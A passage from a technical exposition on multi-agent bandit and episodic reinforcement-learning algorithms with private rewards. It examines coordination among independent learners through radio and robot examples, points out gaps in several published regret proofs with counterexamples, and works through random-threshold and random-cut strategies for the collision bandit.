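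The written proof does not give $\sqrt{A_{\text{joint}}T\log T}$ either. Like the proof for mUCB, it uses too low a cutoff for negligible gaps and gives only order $A_{\text{joint}}\sqrt{T\log T}$. The higher cutoff from the previous section repairs this proof too, and regret is then of order

$$\sqrt{A_{\text{joint}}T\log T},$$

and the cost of signalling is smaller than this once there are more rounds than joint actions.

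### Adding states

Xu and colleagues' mQ-learning-intervals keeps such a list for every state. When the agents reach a state, the next candidate is the joint action on that state's list that they have played least often there, and they break ties by the agreed order. Each agent has upper and lower estimates of each joint action's value, including future reward. An agent deviates if its upper estimate for the candidate is below its lower estimate for another joint action.

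After a step from state $x$ to state $x'$, agent $i$ updates both estimates for the joint action the team played:

$$Q^{\text{up}}\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,Q^{\text{up}}+\alpha_t\left[r^i+V(x')+b_t\right],$$
$$Q^{\text{low}}\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,Q^{\text{low}}+\alpha_t\left[r^i+V(x')-b_t\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha_t$ and the bonus $b_t=c\sqrt{H^3\iota/t}$ are those of optimistic Q-learning, with $c$ a constant and $\iota$ a logarithmic factor. $V(x')$ is the highest upper estimate in the next state, limited to at most $H$. (Xu and colleagues don't label it as the upper one, but their proof requires $V$ to be at least the true optimal value.)

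Both lines contain the same $r^i$ and $V(x')$, so these terms cancel in the difference $Q^{\text{up}}-Q^{\text{low}}$. After $t$ visits, the width of the interval is therefore a weighted sum of bonuses, of order $\sqrt{H^3\iota/t}$ and identical for all agents. Xu and colleagues use this to bound the extra loss from playing through the list instead of choosing the joint action with the highest upper estimate. The extra loss is of the same order as the bonuses already in the proof, so they get the same regret as for common rewards, $\sqrt{H^4SA_{\text{joint}}T}$ up to logarithms.

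### Testing the lower estimate

For elimination to be safe, $Q^{\text{low}}$ must not exceed the true optimal value $Q^*$. Writing out all the updates gives

$$Q^{\text{low}}-Q^*=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\left(V-V^*\right)(x'_i)+\text{noise}-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\,b_i,$$

where $\alpha_t^i$ is the weight of the $i$-th visit after $t$ visits, and each $V$ is the value at the time of that visit. The bonuses are large enough to outweigh the noise. But the first sum is positive because $V$ is optimistic, and nothing offsets it. The proof shows only that the upper estimate is valid. Xu and colleagues then infer that the whole interval contains $Q^*$, which does not follow.

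This error can remove the best joint action. Suppose two robots, each with two actions, start in a hall, and each episode has two steps. The first step gives no reward. Joint action $(1,1)$ leads to an office, where every joint action gives a reward of 0.6. The other three lead to one of 400 storerooms, chosen at random, where no joint action gives a reward. The best policy is to play $(1,1)$ in the hall, which gives a total reward of 0.6 in every episode.

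The office is a single room, so the robots' upper estimate of its value soon falls toward 0.6. Visits to storerooms are spread over 400 rooms, so the upper estimate for each storeroom stays at the maximum, $H=2$, for much longer. Let $\beta=c^2H^3\iota$. After the robots have played each joint action in the hall about $80\beta$ times, their upper estimate for $(1,1)$ is at most about 1.72. Their lower estimate for a joint action that leads to a storeroom is at least about 1.77, although its true value is zero.

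Both robots now reject $(1,1)$ and strike it, if they haven't done so already. From then on they lose 0.6 in every episode, so regret is linear. With $c=1$, ten million steps and a failure probability of 0.01, this happens after at most about 74,000 episodes. The rewards in this example are not random, so the failure has nothing to do with the robots' private samples. It contradicts the claimed bound for the algorithm as written. The proof breaks where it assumes that the joint action with the highest upper estimate is still on the list. (With $H=1$ there is no next step, and the problem does not arise.)

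### A pessimistic next-step value

The natural fix is to update the lower estimate with a pessimistic value $V^{\text{low}}(x')$, which is the highest lower estimate in the next state, or zero if all of them are negative. If this value is at most $V^*$, the first sum above cannot be positive, so $Q^{\text{low}}$ is valid with high probability. By induction backwards from the last step, all lower estimates are valid. The best joint action is safe because its upper estimate is at least its true value, and no other action's lower estimate exceeds that value. In the example, the lower estimates for joint actions that lead to storerooms stay at or below zero.

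The widths now depend on the values of later states, which differ between agents because their rewards differ. The agents still have the same list, since it depends only on visible actions. But the formula for the width no longer applies, and the regret proof has to change.

Worse, the agents may take far too long to rule out bad joint actions. Consider a corridor of ten rooms, one per step, with four joint actions in each room. One leads to the next room and the others lead to a dead end. The only reward is 1, for the right joint action in the last room. The agents play all remaining candidates equally often, so they reach the second room in one in four episodes, the third in one in 16, and the last in one in 262,144.

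Until they have a positive lower estimate in the last room, all their lower estimates in the corridor are zero or negative, so they cannot eliminate anything. The number of episodes this takes grows exponentially with the length of the corridor, and they lose almost the full reward in each one. This version therefore cannot achieve a bound of order $\sqrt{H^4SA_{\text{joint}}T}$ either.

The optimistic value avoids this delay by making unexplored rooms look valuable, so the agents quickly drop dead ends, but it can also make them drop the best joint action. A correct algorithm needs valid lower estimates and a better way to choose among the remaining candidates than playing them all equally often. Xu and colleagues' claimed regret rate for private rewards and visible actions is therefore unproved when episodes have more than one step.

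### The cost of not pooling rewards

In the bandit case, mUCB-Intervals has the same regret rate in $T$ and $A_{\text{joint}}$ as a coordinator that receives one reward per round. But a central coordinator sees all $m$ rewards and can average them, so it needs only $1/m$ as many plays to detect the same gap.

The independent agents lose another factor of 4 because they compare intervals. An index rule stops playing a bad joint action when $2w_a<\Delta_a$, while separating two intervals can require $4w_a<\Delta_a$, which means half the width and therefore four times as many plays. With heavy-tailed rewards the factor is $2^{(1+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, which is 8 for $\varepsilon=0.5$.

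At the same confidence level, the coordinator's leading term is therefore $8\ln T/(m\Delta_a)$ per joint action, compared with $32\ln T/\Delta_a$ for the independent agents. The independent agents' term is larger by a factor of $4m$, which is 8 for the two radios and 40 for a team of ten. In the radio example, the leading terms after a million rounds are about 710 for the coordinator and about 5,680 for the independent agents. For gap-independent bounds, the ratio is $2\sqrt m$. The coordinator must still try each joint action at least once, so adding agents eventually stops helping.

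Independent agents recover a little of this loss, because the first agent whose intervals separate eliminates the candidate for everyone. They could also use their visible actions to send more than this one bit, such as rounded averages, but this would take more signalling rounds. The factor $m$ is therefore the loss under this particular protocol, and another protocol with the same information might lose less.

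Pooling rewards helps less when there are states. The next state is a single random draw that all agents already see, so a coordinator that averages rewards learns no more about the transition probabilities than a single agent does. An error in those probabilities can affect all the reward left in the episode, up to $H$, while a single reward is at most 1.

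## Private rewards and hidden actions: exploring on a schedule, then committing

Suppose now that each radio measures only its own throughput and can't see which channels the others use. Feng and colleagues give the example of sensor or robot teams in the field, where each unit has only its own measurements. The radios can no longer work out one another's choices from common rewards, and they can't signal by deviating from a plan, because the others wouldn't see it.

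The radios still share a clock, so they can follow a timetable, agreed beforehand, that fixes the joint action for certain rounds. In those rounds, each radio can use the timetable to identify the joint action and record its own reward under it. In all other rounds, each radio plays its part of the joint action with the highest average reward in its own records. These averages are private estimates, so the joint action with the highest average may differ between radios. Regret is again measured for the team.

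### Exploring at powers of two

Chang and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm called mDSEE:

1. In exploration phase $\lambda$, the agents play every joint action $g(\lambda)$ times in an agreed order. They fix the function $g$ in advance, and it grows without limit.
2. Each agent computes its own average reward for every joint action.
3. Each agent plays its part of its favourite joint action until the round number reaches the next power of 2. Then the next exploration phase begins.

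The time between exploration phases doubles, so $T$ rounds contain only about $\log_2T$ phases. Exploration therefore adds regret of order $g(\log_2T)\log T$. With $g(\lambda)=\lambda$, this is of order $\log^2T$, which is nearly logarithmic.

Suppose the two radios from the first section receive rewards of 0 or 1, with means of 0.9 for $(1,2)$, 0.8 for $(2,1)$ and 0.2 when both use the same channel. A million rounds include 18 exploration phases. In these phases the radios play each joint action 171 times on schedule, and they lose about 257 in expected reward compared with always playing $(1,2)$.

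Disagreement between the radios causes a far larger expected loss, about 11,000 summed over all phases. Even with 171 samples of each joint action, each radio ranks $(2,1)$ above $(1,2)$ with probability 0.0045, so the two radios rank different joint actions first with probability 0.009. When this happens, they use the same channel and lose 0.7 per round until the next phase, and the last phase takes up almost half of the run.

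Chang and colleagues prove that this loss stays below a constant, however long the run. If every agent's averages are within $\varepsilon$ of the true means, and $\varepsilon$ is less than half the smallest gap, then all agents have the same favourite. Nguyen, Parada and Chang (2026), in *Improved Multiplayer Bandit Algorithms for Bernoulli Rewards*, write the bound on the probability of a larger error at round $t$ as

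$$t^{-g_0\varepsilon^2/(2\ln2)},$$

up to a constant factor, where $g_0$ is the average of $g$ over the phases so far. Since $g_0$ keeps growing, the exponent eventually passes 1, and the sum over all later rounds is finite.

That constant depends heavily on the gap. In the radio example, the expected loss per phase keeps rising until about 17 billion rounds have passed, and the total loss levels off only at several hundred thousand. With $g(\lambda)=\lambda$, the time until disagreement becomes rare grows like $2^{c/\Delta^2}$ for some constant $c$, so halving the gap raises that time to the fourth power. Chang and colleagues' bound is gap-independent, as they call it, only in the sense that mDSEE doesn't take the gap as an input. They also remark that regret improves when $g$ grows more slowly. This applies to the exploration term, but a slower $g$ also makes the agents take even longer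 to agree.

Feng and colleagues state the waiting time explicitly for their timetable algorithm, mHT-DSEE, which also handles heavy-tailed rewards. Their bound contains the term $\Delta_{\max}t_0$, where $t_0$ is the round from which the agents have enough samples to detect the smallest gap. In their experiment the smallest gap was 0.34, and their formula gives $t_0\approx e^{407}$. The experiment lasted a million rounds and ended with a regret of 292, about 275 of it from exploration. The bound is therefore far too pessimistic for that game, where the gaps are large.

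The results of mDSEE simulations also depend on how hard the joint actions are to tell apart. Chang and colleagues used rewards with standard deviations of at most 0.03, so a few samples usually gave all agents the same ranking, and regret stayed low over 100,000 rounds. Chang and Lu (2023) used standard deviations of up to 0.5, and mDSEE's regret varied widely between runs. They attribute this variation to agents choosing mismatched actions when several averages are close.

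### When two joint actions are equally good

Now let the two radios talk to each other, so that they have to use the same channel:

| | Radio 2 on channel 1 | Radio 2 on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Radio 1 on channel 1** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Radio 1 on channel 2** | 0 | 0.9 |

Both radios soon learn that the mismatched pairs are worthless. Their averages for $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ differ only by noise, so each radio prefers either one with probability 1/2, independently of the other. They therefore disagree and receive nothing with probability 1/2, for an expected loss of $0.5\times0.9=0.45$ per round. More exploration shrinks the difference between the two averages, but the difference is still equally likely to be positive or negative. After a million rounds the expected regret is 450,000, exactly what the radios would lose by picking channels at random throughout.

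A coordinator would lose nothing once it had ruled out the mismatches. This is why Chang and Lu say that mDSEE needs a unique optimum. (Some ties are harmless. If $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ were the two best joint actions, radio 1 would use channel 1 in either case, and both choices of radio 2 would be optimal.)

Even with a unique optimum, mDSEE has no gap-independent sublinear regret bound. Suppose $(2,2)$ has a mean reward of 0.899 instead of 0.9. After a million rounds of mDSEE, each radio has 171 scheduled samples of each joint action, far too few to detect a gap of 0.001, and the radios still disagree with probability 0.4997. Their regret is nearly 450,000, while a coordinator that always chose the worse channel would have a regret of 1,000. For any number of rounds, a small enough gap causes this, so the worst-case regret of mDSEE is linear.

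For continuous actions, Parada and colleagues later built their bound for private rewards and hidden actions on a gap-independent rate of order $\sqrt T\log T$, which they credit to Chang and colleagues' 2021 paper. That paper doesn't prove such a rate, and the example rules it out for mDSEE.

### Features that change every round

Near ties do less harm if they don't last. In the contextual bandit of Chang and Lu (2025), the mean reward is a weighted sum of random features that change every round, with unknown weights that stay fixed. With private rewards and hidden actions, the agents first play one fixed joint action for $\sqrt T$ rounds to estimate the weights. They then freeze their estimates, and each agent plays its part of the joint action with the highest upper confidence bound.

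With random features, the agents risk a mismatch only in rounds where the best joint actions happen to be nearly equal. If $n$ exploration rounds leave errors of order $1/\sqrt n$ in the weights, then the share of such rounds is also of order $1/\sqrt n$. Leaving out the numbers of features and joint actions, regret should be about

$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

This is of order $T^{3/4}$ for $n=\sqrt T$ and of order $T^{2/3}$ for the best choice, $n=T^{2/3}$. No minimum gap is needed. But an opponent who picks the features can present a near tie, like the one between the two channels, in every round. Chang and Lu use such a game to explain why they assume random features.

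They claim regret of order $\sqrt T$ for the random case, but their proof omits the largest term of the confidence width when bounding the probability of a near tie. That term comes from regularization, a penalty that pulls the estimated weights toward zero. The penalty's coefficient is $\sqrt T$, so it counts as much as the $\sqrt T$ exploration samples, and its effect doesn't fade as $T$ grows.

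Suppose each joint action has a single feature $x$, drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and a mean reward of $x$. For large $T$, all agents estimate the weight as about 0.25 instead of 1, and their upper bound for a joint action is about $0.25x+0.87|x|$. This bound is 0.55 for a joint action with $x=-0.9$ and 0.11 for one with $x=0.1$, so the agents choose the first, although its mean reward is 1.0 lower. Such mistakes happen in a fixed share of rounds, so the algorithm as written has linear regret here. A lighter penalty, with no confidence bonus after exploration, would avoid this and keep the regret estimate of $T^{2/3}$ above.

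### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

Xu and colleagues extend the approach to episodic MDPs with an algorithm called mEXC. For the first $K'$ episodes, the agents play the joint action they have played least often in the current state, breaking ties by the agreed order. All agents see the state and follow the same rule, so the visit counts are common information. Each agent updates its own optimistic Q-table with its private rewards. After $K'$ episodes, the agents freeze their tables, and each then plays its part of the joint action with the highest entry in its own table. A variant, mEXC-Bellman, stores estimates of the transition probabilities and has the same claimed regret.

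That claim is $H(SA_{\text{joint}})^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. It comes from balancing two losses. Exploration can lose at most $H$ per episode. The proof puts the error after exploration at order $\sqrt{H^4SA_{\text{joint}}/K'}$ and charges it in each of the remaining episodes. The total is then at most about

$$K'H+K\sqrt{\frac{H^4SA_{\text{joint}}}{K'}}.$$

A longer exploration phase increases the first term in proportion to $K'$ but reduces the second only as $1/\sqrt{K'}$. The terms are equal when $(K')^{3/2}=KH\sqrt{SA_{\text{joint}}}$, which gives

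$$K'=(SA_{\text{joint}})^{1/3}(KH)^{2/3}=(SA_{\text{joint}})^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

Each term then equals $H(SA_{\text{joint}})^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. (Xu and colleagues set $K'$ to $(SA_{\text{joint}})^{1/3}K^{2/3}$, which is too short by a factor of $H^{2/3}$ and makes the bound larger by $H^{1/3}$. The exponent of $T$ stays the same.)

The calculation assumes that small errors in the estimates cause small losses. This is true for a coordinator, because confusing two nearly equal joint actions loses only the small difference between their mean rewards, but it can fail badly for independent learners. In the example of two radios that have to meet on a channel, the mean reward is 0.9 for $(1,1)$ and slightly less for $(2,2)$. With four joint actions and a million rounds, the balanced exploration phase takes 15,874 rounds, or about 3,968 per joint action. The table gives the expected loss after exploration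 if rewards are 0 or 1. The coordinator in the table follows the same plan and sees only one radio's rewards.

| Gap between (1,1) and (2,2) | Probability that the radios disagree | Loss of the two radios | Loss of the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 443,000 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.49 | 437,000 | 430 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 120,000 | 720 |
| 0.03 | 0.00003 | 24 | 0.4 |

### Checking the mEXC proof

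The proof reuses the argument for common rewards to conclude that, with high probability, all agents' tables select the same greedy joint action. But that argument requires identical tables. Here the tables are only close to the true values, so different joint actions can maximize them. For example, radio 1 may have entries of 0.904 for $(1,1)$ and 0.897 for $(2,2)$, while radio 2 has 0.898 and 0.903. All four entries are within 0.005 of the true values, yet radio 1 chooses channel 1 and radio 2 chooses channel 2. Breaking ties by the agreed order doesn't help, because neither table contains an exact tie.

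The two-channel game is a valid input for mEXC, with one state and one step. Both good joint actions have practically the same number of visits, and therefore the same bonus, so their ranking depends only on the private rewards. With probability 1/2, the radios disagree and lose 0.9 in every round after exploration. The theorem's regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$ is supposed to hold with any desired probability below 1, so the theorem is false as stated.

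The proof also assumes that exploration visits every combination of state and joint action at least $K'/(SA_{\text{joint}})$ times on average. The corridor from the previous section tests this assumption. In each of its ten rooms, one of four joint actions leads onward and the others lead to a dead end, and the only reward comes in the last room.

With the dead end there are 11 states. For a million episodes, mEXC explores for 35,303 episodes, and the proof counts on about 802 visits to each combination. But least-visited exploration takes the right joint action only a quarter of the time. If that joint action comes last in the agreed order, the visits to successive rooms are

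$$35{,}303,\quad 8{,}825,\quad 2{,}206,\quad 551,\quad 137,\quad 34,\quad 8,\quad 2,\quad 0,\quad 0.$$

The agents never see the ninth room while they explore. Its four entries still have their initial value when the tables freeze, so any agents that reached it later would choose the first joint action in the order, which leads to the dead end. They therefore lose the full reward of 1 in each of the million episodes. Neither noise nor disagreement causes this loss, and a coordinator that followed the same plan would fail too.

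The agents need a run of about 20 million episodes for their exploration phase to reach the last room of this corridor even once. For a fixed corridor, a long enough run solves the problem. But each extra room quadruples the number of exploration episodes they need, while the claimed bound grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

A different exploration rule could avoid this failure. All agents see the states and know the scheduled joint actions, so they can hold shared estimates of the transition probabilities. They could use these estimates to plan routes to rarely visited rooms. Their rewards would still be private, so this rule would not make them agree on the final joint action.

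### With and without a known gap

If the agents in a bandit know that the best joint action leads by at least $\Delta$, a single exploration phase is enough. For rewards between 0 and 1, let them play each joint action

$$n=\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln(2mA_{\text{joint}}T)$$

times, rounded up, and then commit for good. With probability at least $1-1/T$, every agent's averages are all within $\Delta/2$ of the true means, so all agents choose the best joint action. Regret is at most $n\sum_a\Delta_a+1$, which is of order $\log T$. For the radios of the first section, with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, this means 3,318 plays of each joint action and a regret of about 4,980.

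That is slightly below the bound of 5,690 for visible actions, although the algorithm for visible actions doesn't need to know the gap. The timetable makes the agents play very bad joint actions as often as nearly optimal ones, a weakness that isn't apparent in the small example. Each bad joint action therefore adds order $\Delta_a\log T/\Delta^2$ to the regret, compared with order $\log T/\Delta_a$ when agents can eliminate it early.

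*The Price of Decentralization in Top-K Arm Identification* (Xu, Nguyen and Chang, 2026) also relies on a gap. Its agents try all joint actions equally often, and then each picks the best ones from its own data. The bound on the error probability falls like $\exp(-T\Delta^2/(8A_{\text{joint}}))$, which is useful for a fixed gap and a long run. For four joint actions and a gap of 0.001, the exponent reaches −1 only after 32 million rounds.

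If the gap is positive but unknown, mDSEE still achieves regret of order $\log^2T$ in the long run, after a wait that can be exponential in $1/\Delta^2$. Feng and colleagues leave open whether the extra logarithm is necessary. Exploring for $A_{\text{joint}}^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rounds eventually gives higher regret, but the learners agree much sooner, once $T$ exceeds about $A_{\text{joint}}/\Delta^3$, up to logarithms. With four joint actions and a million rounds, this is enough for gaps above about 0.09. In an MDP, a similar argument needs a gap in every state and step that matters, and exploration that reaches those states, neither of which the mEXC theorem assumes.

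Without a lower bound on the gap, none of these algorithms has a valid sublinear regret bound for bandits with fixed reward distributions or for MDPs. Xu and colleagues leave open whether the best possible rate is $\sqrt T$ or $T^{2/3}$. The two-channel game doesn't settle this, because it is a counterexample only for agents that always play their private favourites. Agents with shared randomness could use randomized thresholds instead.

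## Random decision boundaries: agreeing on actions when private estimates differ

The two radios in the previous section failed to meet on a channel because each followed its own ranking of two nearly equal options. They can instead agree beforehand on how large a difference must be before they act on it, and choose that threshold at random.

Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, study this idea in the collision bandit, where two players want different good arms. Suppose two radios share three channels with unknown mean rewards $\mu_1,\mu_2,\mu_3$. A radio alone on a channel receives a reward of 0 or 1 with that channel's mean. If both pick the same channel, they collide and both receive 0. Each radio sees only its own reward, so a 0 can mean a poor channel or a collision. The benchmark is the best pair of channels, and team regret is

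$$R(T)=T\max_{i\neq j}(\mu_i+\mu_j)-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^1_t+r^2_t\right),$$

where $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ are the two radios' rewards. Summing over the radios is right here, because they earn separate rewards.

### Why fixed rules fail

The simplest plan is to explore all channels in turn and then exploit, with radio 1 using the channel it estimates to be best and radio 2 using the one it estimates to be second best. This plan fails when the best two channels are tied, as in the meeting game. If the means are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, the radios rank the first two channels differently with probability 1/2, in which case they collide and lose 1.6 in every remaining round.

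A tolerance $\tau$ seems to solve this. If the best channel leads the second by at least $\tau$, the radios use the ranking as before. If it doesn't, but the second leads the third by at least $\tau$, radio 1 takes the lower-numbered of the top two and radio 2 the higher-numbered. If neither lead reaches $\tau$, radio 1 takes channel 1 and radio 2 takes channel 3.

The tie no longer causes a problem, but a lead equal to the tolerance does. Let $\tau=0.1$ and the means be 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. Each radio measures channel 2's lead over channel 1 as above 0.1 with probability about 1/2. If radio 1 finds the lead above 0.1 and radio 2 doesn't, both use channel 2. In the opposite case, both use channel 1. They therefore collide whenever they disagree about whether the lead is above 0.1, and they still lose about 0.75 per round on average.

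### A random threshold

For any fixed tolerance, some game lies exactly on the decision boundary. Bubeck and Budzinski therefore have the radios use shared randomness to draw $\tau$ uniformly between 0 and $T^{-a}$, after the environment has fixed the means. Both radios use the same $\tau$. If each drew its own, they would often disagree just because their thresholds differed.

Suppose they explore for $T^b$ rounds, which leaves errors of order $T^{-b/2}$ in their averages. They can then collide only if $\tau$ lies within about that distance of the true lead, which has probability of order $T^{-b/2}/T^{-a}=T^{a-b/2}$. When no lead is clear, their choice may be worse than the best pair by up to about $\tau$ per round. Leaving out logarithms, regret is at most of order

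$$T^{b}+T\cdot T^{-a}+T\cdot T^{a-b/2}.$$

The exponents are equal when $b=1-a=1+a-b/2$, which gives $a=1/5$, $b=4/5$, and regret of order $T^{4/5}$. Over a million rounds, the radios explore for about 63,000 rounds and draw a threshold between 0 and 0.063.

Bubeck and Budzinski also consider a full-information version, in which each radio sees a sample from every channel in every round, whatever the radios choose. The two radios' samples are independent. The radios don't need to explore, and their averages have errors of order $T^{-1/2}$ for most of the run. Without the exploration term, the regret is of order $T^{1-a}+T^{a+1/2}$, and setting $a=1/4$ makes it of order $T^{3/4}$.

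### Two radios that have to meet

The same calculation applies to the two-by-two team game from the previous section, where the radios receive nothing unless they use the same channel. Suppose $(2,2)$ has a mean of 0.9 and $(1,1)$ has a slightly lower mean. Each radio now uses channel 2 only if its average for $(2,2)$ exceeds its average for $(1,1)$ by more than $\tau$, where $\tau$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. The table gives the expected loss after the same exploration phase as before, in a run of a million rounds.

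| Gap between (2,2) and (1,1) | Each radio follows its private favourite | Shared random threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 443,000 | 34,000 |
| 0.01 | 120,000 | 73,000 |
| 0.03 | 24 | 91,000 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 97,000 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The worst average loss falls from 443,000 to about 97,000, but the average loss rises sharply in games with gaps of 0.03 or 0.05. Some runs also lose far more than the average. At a gap of 0.05, $\tau$ falls between the two radios' measured differences with probability 0.08, and the radios then disagree for the rest of the run.

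The radios can avoid this risk by moving the threshold steadily from 0 to 0.1 over the run, which requires only a common clock, not shared randomness. The expected loss is the same, but they disagree in about 8% of the rounds instead of having an 8% chance of disagreeing in all of them.

Neither version can achieve regret below order $T^{3/4}$ in this game, even with full information. Let the gap range from $-s$ to $s$, where $s=T^{-1/4}$ and a negative gap means that $(1,1)$ is better. With at most $T$ samples, radio 1 can't reliably distinguish gaps that differ by much less than $1/\sqrt T$. If radio 1 changes from mostly channel 1 to mostly channel 2 within the range, it uses each channel with probability at least 1/4 over a stretch of gaps at least of order $1/\sqrt T$ wide. Whatever radio 2 does there, the radios miss each other at least a quarter of the time. This stretch covers a fraction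 of order $T^{-1/4}$ of the range.

If radio 1 doesn't make this change, then at one end of the range it picks the worse channel with probability at least 1/4, which loses order $s=T^{-1/4}$. In both cases, a typical gap from this range leads to a loss of order $T^{-1/4}$ per round. (With ordinary feedback the radios could signal by deliberately missing each other, so the argument covers only the full-information version.)

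### The geometric obstacle

In the collision bandit, the radios can achieve regret better than $T^{3/4}$ because they can change channels one at a time without much loss. To see where they would have to do this, we can plot all triples of means with the same sum, which lie in a plane with the three-way tie at the centre. The distance $r$ from the centre measures how much the means differ, and the direction gives their ranking. A circle around the centre passes through three sectors, in which the best pairs of channels are 1 and 3, 1 and 2, and 2 and 3.

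At each border between sectors, one channel stays in the best pair and the other is replaced. The radios avoid colliding there if only the radio on the replaced channel switches. They start in the first sector, with radio 1 on channel 3 and radio 2 on channel 1.

1. When channel 2 replaces channel 3, radio 2 stays on channel 1 and radio 1 moves to channel 2.
2. When channel 3 replaces channel 1, radio 1 stays on channel 2 and radio 2 moves to channel 3.
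3. When channel 1 replaces channel 2, radio 2 stays on channel 3 and radio 1 moves to channel 1.

After a full circle, the radios have swapped channels. A fixed rule that always picks the best pair must give the same assignment at the start and end of the circle, so both radios have to switch at once at some border. For example, suppose radio 1 always takes the higher-numbered of the best two channels and radio 2 takes the lower-numbered. If channel 2 is best and channels 1 and 3 are nearly tied, radio 1 may estimate that channels 1 and 2 are the best pair while radio 2 estimates that channels 2 and 3 are. Both then use channel 2.

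Liu and Sellke (2022), in *The Pareto Frontier of Instance-Dependent Guarantees in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that every rule has this problem. They place more than 100 points evenly around a circle of radius at least 0.1. For any rule, there are two points, at most two places apart, such that radios with these estimates lose at least 0.01 per round.

### A cut in a random direction

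Bubeck and Budzinski put the swap inside a sector instead of at a border. They cut the sector where channels 1 and 2 are best along a random direction, and the radios have opposite assignments on the two sides of the cut. Two thin strips run along the cut, in which one radio uses channel 3, the worst channel.

| Region, in order around the circle | Radio 1 | Radio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels 1 and 3 are best | 3 | 1 |
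| Channels 1 and 2 are best, before the cut | 2 | 1 |
| First strip | 3 | 1 |
| Second strip | 3 | 2 |
| Channels 1 and 2 are best, after the cut | 1 | 2 |
| Channels 2 and 3 are best | 3 | 2 |

Between neighbouring rows, counting the last and first as neighbours, only one radio changes channel, and it never moves to the other radio's channel. Two radios whose estimates fall in neighbouring regions therefore don't collide.

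In round $t$ of the full-information version, each strip is $w_t=16\sqrt{\ln T/t}$ wide. With probability at least $1-1/T$, the radios' estimates differ by less than $w_t$ in every round. In that case, the estimates never fall on opposite sides of both strips, so the radios never collide.

The remaining loss comes from using channel 3 in the strips. This loss is at most about $r$ per round, since $r$ measures how much the means differ. The probability that the true means lie within $2w_t$ of the cut is at most $3w_t/r$, which falls as $r$ grows because a strip of fixed width covers a smaller angle farther from the centre. Multiplying the two bounds cancels $r$, so the expected loss per round is of order $w_t$ however far apart the means are. With a threshold, by contrast, a disagreement could lose 1.6 per round even when the relevant gap was tiny.

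Adding the loss from ordinary estimation errors, Bubeck and Budzinski obtain

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)]\le 10\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\le 320\sqrt{T\ln T}.$$

Two radios that stay on channels 1 and 2 lose at most 1 per round, so this bound is informative only after about 1.5 million rounds.

The full-information version again needs no shared randomness. The cut can rotate through the sector once between rounds $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$, for each $k$, so that any given triple of means is near the cut in only a small share of the rounds. The radios can work out the cut's position from the current time.

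### Exploring without colliding

With ordinary bandit feedback, each radio learns only about the channels it uses, and one radio may finish exploring before the other. Bubeck and Budzinski add more regions around the borders and the cut, in which the radios explore in blocks of four rounds. If channel 1 is clearly in the best pair and channels 2 and 3 are close, the radios play $(2,1)$, $(3,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,3)$, so each radio samples all three channels in every block.

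Once a radio has identified channels 1 and 2 as the best, it follows the schedule $(2,1)$, $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$, $(1,2)$ in this part of the plane. It still avoids the other radio's channel in every round, even if the other radio is still exploring. Regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, and with probability at least $1-1/T$ the radios never collide. The theorem's constant is $2^{20}$, so the bound falls below $T$ only after about 34 trillion rounds.

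The proof for bandit feedback uses shared randomness to place the cut. Bubeck and Budzinski don't know whether radios could achieve the same regret without it and still avoid collisions. If the cut instead changed over time, it could reach estimates that had been far from any border, and a radio might then need accurate averages for channels it stopped using long ago. A deterministic strategy achieves the same regret rate if the radios accept some collisions. In that strategy, a radio that receives nothing for about $40\sqrt{T\ln T}$ rounds infers that it may be sharing a channel.

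### The price of private estimates

Bubeck and Budzinski also prove that in the full-information version, there is a distribution of means for which every pair of strategies has expected regret of at least order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. The random cut is therefore optimal in this version, up to a constant.

The logarithm comes from the width of the strips. Suppose they are $k/\sqrt T$ wide. The private estimates typically differ by order $1/\sqrt T$, so radios near the cut end up on opposite sides of the strips with a probability of about $e^{-ck^2}$, for some constant $c$. The losses per round are then roughly

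$$\underbrace{\frac{k}{r\sqrt T}\cdot r}_{\text{using the worst channel}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{r\sqrt T}\,e^{-ck^2}}_{\text{colliding}}.$$

If $r$ is of order 1, a constant $k$ keeps both terms at order $1/\sqrt T$. But if $r=T^{-\varepsilon}$ for a small $\varepsilon>0$, the channels are nearly equal and a collision still loses almost all the reward. The second term is then larger by a factor of $T^\varepsilon$, and $k$ must grow like $\sqrt{\log T}$ to offset this. As a result, the strips add regret of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ per round.

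The actual proof covers all strategies, not just those that use strips. It puts the means on a circle of radius proportional to $T^{-\varepsilon}$ and shows that a radio's choice probabilities can't change quickly along that circle. Somewhere on the circle the radios must swap channels 1 and 2, and to do so without risking a collision they need a stretch where channel 3 is in use.

If both radios saw the same samples, they would have the same estimates, so they could always agree on the best pair of channels and take one each. Their averages would be off by order $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$, and these errors sum to regret of order $\sqrt T$. A coordinator could reduce this regret by a factor of about $\sqrt2$ by combining two independent sets of samples, but it couldn't improve the order. Private estimates therefore raise the regret by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log T}$, or about 3.7 for a million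 rounds, ignoring constants.

This lower bound also covers bandits in which colliding radios still observe an ordinary sample of the channel, because full information includes everything those radios would observe. It does not transfer directly to the original collision bandit, where a collision changes what the radios observe. The radios can therefore communicate through collisions, and the proof assumes that they can't.

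### More agents and channels

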